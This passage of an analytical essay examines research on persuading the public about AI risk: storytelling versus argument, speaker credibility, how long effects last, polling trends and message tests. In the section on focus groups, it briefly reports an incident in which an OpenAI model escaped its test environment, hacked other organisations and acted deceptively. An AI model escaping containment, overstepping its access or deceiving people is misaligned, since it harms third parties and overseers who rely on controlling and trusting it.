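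| The eight-year-old | 3:11 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control | 4:11 | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Overall, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned and 81% said they had become more supportive of regulation. Wilson concludes that public opinion about AI risk is easy to influence. His questions favored that conclusion, because they had three answer options for "more" and only one for "less". He also asked people to judge how the text had affected them, which practically gives away the purpose of the study. The Harvard audience instead answered the same question before and after an hour of discussion, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The two groups differed in many ways, but some of the gap in results probably comes from the wording of the questions.

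Twenty of the 100 readers were also Wilson's friends and family, and he says he had been talking to them about AI risk for months.

The story ranked highest on both questions, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). The gap in concern between the story and the text about literal goals would be barely significant if tested alone. But Wilson singled it out because it was the largest, and the largest of several gaps will often reach significance by chance.

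Wilson also reports a "moderate impact on shifting concern levels", based on an effect size called Cohen's f. This is a mistake, because here f measures how much the four texts differ from one another, and not how far they moved their readers. It can be calculated directly from F, the statistic in his test of those differences:

f = √(F × (texts − 1) ÷ (people − texts)) = √(1.67 × 3 ÷ 96) = 0.228

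Wilson's effect size is therefore the same non-significant result in another form. If the texts really differ by that much, a study would need a little over 200 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That would be affordable, since Wilson paid about $126 for his 80 readers from Prolific.

Even a larger study would not cleanly compare stories with arguments, because much of Wilson's story is a debate between two unnamed people about whether to release a product. The story also begins with real incidents, such as a Bing chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor. It has no characters to care about, and it took the longest to read.

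### The book, the film and the YouTube channels

None of these studies tested the effect of reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book or watching Roher's film. The Harvard event comes closest to testing the book, but a short talk followed by a critical interview is very different from six hours of audiobook. The Observatory tested several videos, including PewDiePie's, but not the animated explainers and long retellings that channels such as Rational Animations and AI in Context make. The experiments on AI risk with randomised comparisons used very short material, such as Ward's stories about victims and the headlines shown to participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

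Testing the film would not be especially hard now that people can stream it. A researcher could recruit several thousand people, offer a randomly chosen half of them a small payment to watch it, and survey everyone a few weeks later as part of a questionnaire on many subjects. Not everyone would accept, so the researcher would have to correct for that:

effect on those who watched because of the offer = difference between the two halves ÷ difference in the share who watched

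Suppose that 30% of the first half watch the film and nobody in the second half does. If average concern is 1.5 points higher in the first half, the effect on those who watched is 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 points. This calculation assumes that the offer itself doesn't affect people who turn it down. Because it keeps those people in the comparison, the result can't be due to the film attracting people who already worry about AI.

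### Does half of the effect last?

Georgiadis, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares all measured people's responses within minutes of showing them the material, and none followed up later. Otto writes that, according to previous research, "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time", but doesn't name the research.

The figure closely matches one in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) and may come from it. Coppock analysed 18 experiments, most of them replications of other researchers' work, on subjects such as free trade, gun control and the death penalty. In each one, people read or watched something, answered questions straight away, and answered them again about ten days later. Persistence, defined as the effect at the second survey divided by the effect at the first, averaged 44%.

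That average covers very different results. The effect of one way of wording a question about gun control had disappeared after ten days, while 93% of the effect of evidence about the death penalty remained. Coppock had predicted this kind of difference. In the weighted-average model of attitudes, a frame changes how much weight people give to aspects of an issue, and those weights can soon drift back, while new information adds another aspect. In the experiments where he expected strong persistence, 58% of the effect remained, compared with 18% where he expected weak persistence. The effect of a warning that explains why an AI might resist being switched off should therefore last longer than that of one that reminds people of *The Terminator*, though nobody has tested this with warnings about AI.

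The best comparison for an article about AI risk is probably *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers randomly assigned 3,571 Americans (a figure from the paper's *Errata*) to read either nothing or one of five real opinion pieces, which each took two to four minutes to read. The pieces took libertarian positions on railways, climate change, income tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Readers moved towards the writer's view by 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations. The researchers surveyed the participants again after 10 days, when 84% replied, and after 30 days, when 69% did.

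About 52% of the effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30, a pattern that surprised the researchers. The piece on veterans raised agreement with its writers by 28 percentage points at first and by 14 a month later, according to a column from the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that funded the study and employed two of its authors.

If the effects of the Observatory's items faded in the same way, the average rise of 6.8 points in people's estimates would have shrunk to 3.4 after a month. It may well have shrunk further. Coppock and his co-authors compared readers with people who had read nothing, so their starting figure was the article's real effect or close to it. The 6.8 points come from a study without a comparison group and may include a good deal of politeness, which would presumably fade faster than a change of mind.

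Other experiments also suggest that half is a high estimate. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared the effects of sending 2,588 people either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained after one message and 83% after three, although three messages had been no more persuasive than one at first. After eight weeks the advantage of repetition had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. Similarly, Howell's survey of people who saw *The Age of Stupid* found that their extra concern about the climate had faded within about three months.

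People may remember facts about a subject after their opinions of it have reverted. *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift* describes an experiment in which people received facts about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Their knowledge remained fairly accurate, but their opinions of the law typically drifted back within a few weeks. Similarly, someone who read Yudkowsky and Soares's book might still be able to explain its argument about evolution and contraception months later, but be no more worried about AI than before.

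Outside an experiment, though, people often come across new warnings, and awareness has grown. The Observatory has asked Americans four times to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI, robots or something similar was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024, and Otto reports 24% in the most recent survey. He calls this a rough measure, because some respondents don't take the questions seriously. The last rise is still larger than chance would easily explain with about 300 respondents, but books, films, company heads or the AI systems people now use at work could have caused it.

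## Does it matter who delivers the same warning?

To isolate a speaker's effect, a researcher has to give everyone the same warning and change only the name attached to it. None of the studies of AI warnings described so far did this, but psychologists have run such tests on other topics for more than seventy years.

### Reasons to believe a speaker

Suppose an AI researcher and a film director both say, "We don't know how to keep control of a system more capable than we are." The researcher should rate higher on expertise, because a researcher is in a position to know this, while the director must have learned it from one. It is less clear who should rate higher on trustworthiness, because the audience has to guess what each speaker gains by saying it.

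In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken wrote that listeners may suspect a speaker of knowing only one side of a matter, or of knowing both and hiding one to please somebody. Speakers who say the opposite of what listeners expect are less open to either suspicion. In one experiment, a politician's speech in favour of environmental protection was more persuasive when readers thought he had given it to supporters of business. Elaine Walster and colleagues had similarly found in 1966 that a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

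If people trust speakers who argue against their own interests, the head of an AI company should be good at warning about AI, because he seems to be criticizing his own product. But cynics will think he is promoting it. Jacob Coxon's motives are harder to question because he gave up his job at Anthropic. The theory therefore can't predict who will be more persuasive until someone asks the audience what they think each speaker stands to gain.

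People may also listen more to someone who resembles them, partly because they assume that person shares their values. Americans rate AI scientists poorly on shared values, so a generalist might be rated higher. A related idea is that most warnings about AI come from nerdy white men, which gives other people the impression that nobody like them is worried.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the public about AI, doubts that this explains public attitudes. In its surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation or a pause, while the idea would predict the reverse. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, since women might be even more worried if more of the warnings came from women.

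Campaigners could also combine experts with ordinary people. Sustainability Online's *US consumers more likely to support environmental issues when backed by scientists* describes a study in which scientists and ordinary citizens both endorsed environmental solutions. People who saw both endorsements were willing to act on the advice, for instance by donating, even when powerful institutions opposed it.

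### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students booklets of four short articles, each followed by the name of its supposed source. The same article was attributed to a trusted source in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. One article, on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% considered trustworthy.

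To avoid demand effects, the researchers collected students' opinions five days beforehand, in what looked like an unrelated national survey. They also had a guest lecturer hand out the booklets, saying he wanted live data for a talk on communication. The table shows the percentage of readers who moved towards an article's conclusion minus the percentage who moved away from it.

| Subject | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
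|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Steel shortage | A planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
| Antihistamines | A medical journal | 22.6% | A popular picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A film gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

Only 61 students answered all three questionnaires, so each figure for a single topic comes from 25 to 36 readers, and the differences between topics may be due to chance. Still, the source mattered most for atomic submarines, which few history students could judge for themselves, and a trusted source had no advantage for cinemas, which they all knew. A warning about superintelligence has more in common with the submarine article.

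Students learned almost as many facts from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, answering 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly compared with 84.0%. They had read *Pravda*'s article properly but didn't accept its conclusion.

Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Net change had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen from 6.6% to 14.0% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students gradually stopped connecting what they had read with who had written it. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same explanation to false news stories with warning labels. People stop connecting the label with the story and start to believe the story again.

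A warning from a distrusted chief executive might therefore have more influence after a month than on the day he gives it. However, Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people always think of a speaker and a position together, as many people who know of Eliezer Yudkowsky probably do with him and extinction. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín also found that the effect was stronger when people learned about the source after the message, as the Yale students did, but news reports usually name the source first.

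The experiment had no version without a named source, so the gap could mean that Oppenheimer helped, that *Pravda* hurt, or both. Hovland and Weiss thought the gap arose mostly because readers rejected the distrusted sources. If so, avoiding speakers the audience distrusts matters more for campaigners than finding the speaker it most admires.

### When credibility matters

Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of such research in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004). The more credible source was usually more persuasive, but in some conditions it was less so. Brian Sternthal and colleagues found in 1978 that people who already agreed with a message were more persuaded by a moderately credible source than by a highly credible one. Perhaps they felt the less credible source needed help and thought of supporting arguments themselves. A famous scientist may therefore add little at a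 meeting of people who already worry about AI.

A later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), combined 54 sets of data from experiments that attributed a message to either a credible or a non-credible source and measured attitudes at least twice. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that the credible source had an average advantage of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations immediately after the message, depending on the statistical model.

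This is larger than the average advantage of stories over arguments, but the comparison favors source credibility because Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments whose participants saw one source as more credible than the other. An AI researcher and a documentary director would both look credible next to *Pravda*, so the difference between them should be much smaller.

Kumkale and colleagues also expected credibility to matter most to people who had little else to judge by. They separated subjects on which people already had attitudes, such as gun control, from unfamiliar ones, such as an invented product or peace talks between two little-known countries. They then looked at whether people knew much about the subject, had a personal stake in it or received the message more than once.

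A messenger's credibility had more influence on people who were less able or motivated to think about the message, but only when they had no existing attitude. That influence faded quickly.

If this applies to AI, the speaker should matter more for a short post than for a book. Someone who sees only a headline about losing control of AI has little except the speaker's name to judge it by, while someone who finishes a six-hour audiobook has had plenty of time to judge the argument. However, the effect of a famous name on people who read only the headline may not last.

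### A scientist and a journalist on AI's electricity use

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) comes close to the strict test for a message about AI. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or nothing. Two texts claimed that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and more with suitable policies. The other two warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

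The two texts in each pair were almost identical, except that one cited scientific research and the other cited a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows the difference between each group's average rating and that of the people who had read nothing.

| Message | From scientists | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
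| AI can save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses as much electricity as a country | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by no more than 2. The messenger made a significant difference to only one other outcome, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. With more than a dozen outcomes, chance could easily produce one such result. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Rebecca Hafner and colleagues, who tested four kinds of messenger for advice on home heating. The wording of the advice made a difference, but how knowledgeable or trustworthy the messenger was did not.

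Brodeur and colleagues could still have missed a small effect. They planned for 394 people per group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. With groups of about 430, they would have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations roughly two times in three.

The result may not apply to warnings about extinction. The experiment described its messengers in only a few words and gave them no name, face or obvious motive. The news articles reported scientists' findings, so a reader who trusted scientists had reason to believe both versions. An AI company's chief executive and a film director differ much more in what they know and what they stand to gain.

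The kind of claim matters too. People can measure electricity use, and each text linked to a source. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction, so listeners have to rely more on the judgement of whoever estimates it. By Kumkale and colleagues' reasoning, this should make the speaker more important.

One result, however, suggests that a warning about extinction could worry people about humanity's future whoever delivers it. People who read the warning about electricity also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, and this happened with both messengers.

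### Telling people that scientists agree

A communicator can also rely on scientists' credibility by reporting their views. According to the gateway belief model, developed in research on climate change, people who learn that scientists agree raise their estimate of how widely scientists agree, and then change their own beliefs and their support for action.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies this model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus led people to perceive more agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Both were associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. Hope played a larger part when people thought scientists could work together effectively, and beliefs played a larger part when they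 didn't.

The evidence from these two experiments is weaker than it may seem, because the effects on support for AI research were indirect, through hope. The researchers controlled who saw a consensus message but not who became hopeful, and hopeful people may have supported AI research for other reasons. The experiments also didn't vary the speaker, and the message was good news about AI rather than a warning.

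A communicator couldn't honestly use the same method to warn about extinction, because experts disagree about the risk. "Many researchers think there is a serious chance of catastrophe" is true, but it doesn't describe a consensus.

Reporting scientists' views may also change how people see the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that messages about the consensus on climate change tell people about climate scientists' traits as well as the climate. Similarly, someone who hears that many AI researchers fear their own field might come to see them as more honest, or as more reckless for staying in it. A survey that measures trust only before the warning would not detect this change.

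### Company heads in the focus groups

The firm Engagious tested warnings that used company heads as authorities. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

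The script in late July argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

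Company heads may be poor messengers for conservatives, but that needs a proper test. The result is surprising because Republicans trust AI brands more than Democrats do, so they might have been expected to take the heads of AI companies more seriously. Perhaps people can like a company's products without believing its chief executive. Or perhaps liberals were more receptive to the warning and would have believed it from anyone.

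The focus groups can't show whether the speaker matters because Engagious never gave the same warning to a different speaker. It replaced an appeal to authority with an example, which changed the content. For the August script, it also added an acknowledgment that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and replaced the complaint that AI made people dumber with one that it was "dehumanizing." Participants then brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films.

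Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, but focus groups are small, and a few talkative people can influence the rest. It doesn't name a sponsor, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and the script for the other side "opposition", which suggests the research was meant to help a campaign.

With those reservations, the account of the incident may have worked because it gave people something to judge for themselves, without having to decide whether to trust Musk. This explanation fits Kumkale and colleagues' findings. If it is right, speakers with low credibility could still persuade people by giving a strong example.

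### No direct comparison on AI risk

No published experiment seems to have tested how the public responds to the same warning about advanced AI from a storyteller and from a technologist, though two studies came close.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, chosen as a highly esteemed expert. Another, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a vivid scenario in the near future. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Because each author's text was different, a difference in reactions could be due to the author or the text. The readers were also AI experts, who are less likely than the general public to rely on a famous name when judging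 a warning.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) instead showed American voters statements about AI by public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment". Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man got 44% agreement, and Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress got 38%. The investor Marc Andreessen's view that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has created came last with 32%.

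Voters saw these statements without names, so the figures show which statements they liked but not whom they would believe. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to a random half of the sample, the difference in agreement between the halves would have measured the effect of naming each speaker. Altman's 38% might have been higher or lower with his name attached. Adding names to an anonymous survey costs almost nothing, so the lack of such a study on AI risk is hard to excuse.

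### Two speakers and two forms

A better experiment would also vary the form of the warning. It needs four versions of a ten-minute video:

| | Argument to camera | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned as an AI researcher | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Captioned as a documentary director | Version 3 | Version 4 |

The script has to be identical within each column. If a researcher and a director each recorded it, they would also differ in voice, age and charm, so it would be better to film one presenter and change only the caption and introduction. Someone who has worked in both AI research and film could truthfully appear under either caption. Repeating this with several presenters would be better still, because a result from one might depend on that person.

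The experiment would randomly assign people to the four versions and later ask how concerned they are about advanced AI on a 100-point scale, among questions on other subjects. It should also ask who the speaker was, how expert and honest the speaker seemed, and what the speaker stood to gain. If viewers didn't notice the caption, a null result wouldn't show whether the speaker matters. A fifth group would watch something unrelated, to test whether any of the versions raised concern.

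Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between the speakers, using the usual 5% significance test. They need:

people per speaker = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Each speaker appears in two versions, so the design requires about 545 people per version and 2,180 in total, not counting the people shown the unrelated video.

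It takes many more people to find out whether the speaker's effect depends on the form. Suppose the researcher raises concern by 4 points more than the director in the argument, but by only 1 point more in the story. The difference between those differences, called the interaction, is 3 points. It combines the chance errors of four separate averages, so the calculation becomes:

people per version = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 2,180

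That makes 8,720 people in total, four times as many as before. With 2,180 people, the experiment would detect a 3-point interaction less than a third of the time. The next table gives the totals for other effect sizes.

| True size of the effect (points) | Total needed to detect a difference between speakers | Total needed to detect an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 240 | 970 |
| 5 | 780 | 3,140 |
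| 3 | 2,180 | 8,720 |
| 2 | 4,910 | 19,620 |

The average effect in Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis was about 9 points, for sources that people saw as clearly different in credibility. An effect of 3 points or less seems more likely for a researcher and a director, so a pilot study with 100 people would be almost useless for choosing between them.

The researchers should survey people again a month later, because the Yale students' preference for trusted sources had disappeared by then. If 69% reply, as in the study of newspaper opinion pieces, the experiment would need to start with about 3,200 people to detect the speaker effect or 12,600 to detect the interaction. Asking about concern a week or so before the video and adjusting for the answers would reduce these numbers, by roughly half if those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. Wilson paid about $1.60 per person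 for his short survey. At that rate, surveying 12,600 people would cost about $20,000, not counting the follow-up, and a survey with a ten-minute video would cost more.

Even a large experiment with identical scripts would leave out much of what a good director contributes, such as choosing whom to film, what to cut and when to let a silence run. An experiment comparing directors and researchers as they normally work would have to give both the same brief and budget and let them make their own videos. It would need many of each, because one director's film, even with ten thousand viewers, can't show what directors in general can do.

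## Does concern about AI turn into political action?

Two pollsters who asked the same questions in 2025 and 2026 found that Americans had become warier of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest in its series of surveys with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, eleven months after its previous poll on AI.

| Share of American adults who say that | 2025 | 2026 |
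|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73% | 79% |
| They have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% | 70% |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% | 74% |

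The two questions about harm give different levels partly because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Gallup's 39% is close to the 40% it found in 2023, though the figure dipped in between. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share who think AI does more harm than good has risen from 30% in 2023 to 47% now.

### What caused the rise?

Roher's documentary can't explain Quinnipiac's figures, because it opened in American cinemas four days after the interviews ended. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out between the two polls, but it is about extinction, and the largest rise in the table, 14 points, was on a question about jobs. None of the questions in the table mentions extinction or loss of control.

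A lot else happened in those months. The share of Americans who had used AI tools to research something rose from 37% to 51%, so some people may have formed their opinions by using the tools. The share of workers who worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In August 2025 the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The summer's hacks by AI agents and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger came too late to affect Quinnipiac's figures, but they will make any later rise just as hard to explain. News like this reaches the whole country at once, so researchers lack an unexposed comparison group like the one Jacobsen had, people who lived far from a cinema showing Gore's film.

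LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Opinium attributes this to warnings from people inside the AI industry, which would be evidence that technologists can influence the public. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings.

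But people are poor judges of why their behaviour changed, and Opinium's question supplied the reason. In a June survey published by King's College London, 42% of 2,055 British adults already said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Some of Opinium's respondents had probably cut down on AI earlier, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

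### Private worry and public pressure

Using a chatbot less puts no pressure on a government, and many people haven't even cut back. According to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons still use AI every week.

Politicians are more likely to respond to an issue that voters rank highly. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in people's unprompted answers about important problems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue such low priority, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens to it. No comparable ranking seems to exist from after the incidents of summer 2026.

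Trippenbach and colleagues also found that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the international summit at Bletchley Park, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the stories about AI and suicide in late August 2025. Search data is useful evidence because people aren't tailoring their answers to a pollster. But services that publish search trends usually set the busiest period to 100, so "near zero" may only mean that searches were much less frequent than at a later peak.

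Worry about AI is even harder to connect with votes. The *UK AI Compass* reports that voters who have left Britain's governing Labour Party are the most worried about AI. Among them, those who have given up on the political system lean towards Reform, while those who think someone can still fix it lean towards the Greens. But the worry may have had little to do with their leaving, since people who feel that life is getting worse might turn against both AI and the government.

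### Seismic's eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the sample by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

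The study used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Making people choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give nearly everything a high score.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, followed by children. Weapons did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk ranked lowest in every demographic group, but in the results section it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

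A simple MaxDiff score works like this:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose Anna and Ben each see four messages, and either would sign a petition after reading a message they rate 5 or higher for persuasiveness. The table gives invented ratings for each person.

| Message | Anna's rating out of 10 | Ben's rating out of 10 | MaxDiff score from either |
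|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9 | 4 | +1 |
| Children | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Weapons | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Extinction | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Messages that would get them to sign | All four | None | |

Anna and Ben make the same choices, so MaxDiff gives them the same scores. The message about extinction scores −1 for both, even though it would get Anna to sign and leave Ben unmoved. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average zero however persuasive the messages are, and even an excellent message can come last.

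Seismic's result therefore shows that Americans found the extinction messages less compelling than the others. It doesn't show that those messages fail to move people, although Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme". Most of Wilson's readers said that a few minutes of reading about catastrophic risk had made them more supportive of regulation, and his flattering questions probably don't account for all of that. Seismic could have learned more by using what market researchers call an anchored MaxDiff, which would have meant also asking people after each set of four whether any of the messages would get them to act.

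Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, a one-line story about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero. A different set of three extinction messages might also have given that theme a higher or lower average.

Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected the danger from AI with politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner who chose the jobs message because it came top might therefore find that people agree with it but respond by retraining rather than taking political action.

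### An experiment on willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. In results released in March 2026, human extinction reportedly scored lowest, with 14 points out of 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

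The 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The top harm has exactly 100 points, which suggests that the index compares harms with one another. A common way to build such an index is:

score = 100 × (result for this harm − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

Extinction's score of 14 fits two very different findings. If the index sets the lowest result at 0 and the highest at 100, and the share who signed ranged from 20% to 30%, a harm that led 21.4% to sign would score 14. (A harm can come last overall and still score above zero if the index averages several measures and it wasn't last on all of them.) But if the index expresses each result as a percentage of the highest, extinction had only about a seventh of the effect of environmental harms.

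The experiment doesn't seem to have varied the speaker. In its proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants, Social Change Lab planned to vary the harm across eight groups and measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign, but didn't mention using different speakers. So the result can't show whether people would have responded better to the extinction warning from a novelist or from Geoffrey Hinton.

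If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 430 people. If about a quarter of each group signed, the signing rates for two harms would have to differ by nearly six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The order of harms with similar scores is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the scores of 100 and 14 is more likely to be real.

Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action. Social Change Lab didn't randomly assign people to feel angry, so people who were already inclined to protest may have been angrier about what they read. But if anger does lead to action, that would help explain the ranking, because people can be angry with the owner of a data centre that raises their town's electricity bills.

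### Worry and action give different rankings

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a survey of 2,004 British adults conducted in the first quarter of 2026 by Teneo, a consultancy that helps companies make the case for AI. Respondents picked the single most important drawback of AI from six options, and electricity and other resource costs came last, with 6%. In Social Change Lab's British results, environmental harms came first.

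Perhaps few people think of electricity when they think about AI, but many are willing to act once they have read about how much AI uses. Teneo also asked what worried people most, while Social Change Lab measured what they would do. If this explains the contrast, a campaign that used an ordinary opinion poll to choose its message could choose badly.

Teneo's most popular answer was "unpredictable harms", at 24%. The full option was that AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it and may do large-scale or irreversible harm. This is fairly similar to the warning that came last in both message tests, but it doesn't mention extinction, and someone who just wanted better regulation could have chosen it.

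Teneo concludes that the British worry about "safety – not jobs", but this depends on the question's format. People could choose only one drawback, even if they worried about both, and Teneo split the economic drawbacks into middle-income jobs (15%) and creative industries (13%). People were asked about jobs directly in the April 2026 survey behind King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment and seven in ten were worried about its economic effects.

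### Starting from present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with jobs and children, and they give psychological reasons for avoiding the topic of extinction. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they may dismiss a message like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a story like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, and they engage more with information they can relate to their own lives.

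The first reason is the weakest. In 2022 a project led by Richard Klein, with about twenty laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known findings. Seismic's own results don't fit it well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than the ones on inequality and mental health. Focus group participants brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and children were among the strongest themes. Personal relevance explains these results better than fear of death does.

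Other organisations give similar advice. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wants people to see AI as something that affects their material lives. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to climate campaigners, who made a global problem tangible by connecting it with local ones such as traffic pollution. According to Neuroscience News, Hoes and Gilardi's research also found that most people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a threat to humanity.

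Opposition to data centres is the best real-world example of concern turning into political action. Quinnipiac found that Americans oppose building a data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Opponents have a specific building to stop and a local official who can stop it, and they have already blocked some projects.

Supporters of this approach sometimes contrast such campaigns with the small turnout at protests about extinction. A march past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, which had about 300 people at its peak, is a poor test of the extinction message because the marchers' concerns included art, labour and democracy as well as safety. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the march was organised by PauseAI, which wants to pause development of the most powerful systems,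 and Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. It was also far larger than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people.

### Saying "extinction" bluntly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, takes the opposite view. In its 2024 communications strategy, it argued that audiences are tired of politics as usual and notice when someone is trying to manage them, so speakers who plainly say what they believe will stand out. It also argued that lawmakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. A law passed for other reasons may not address that danger.

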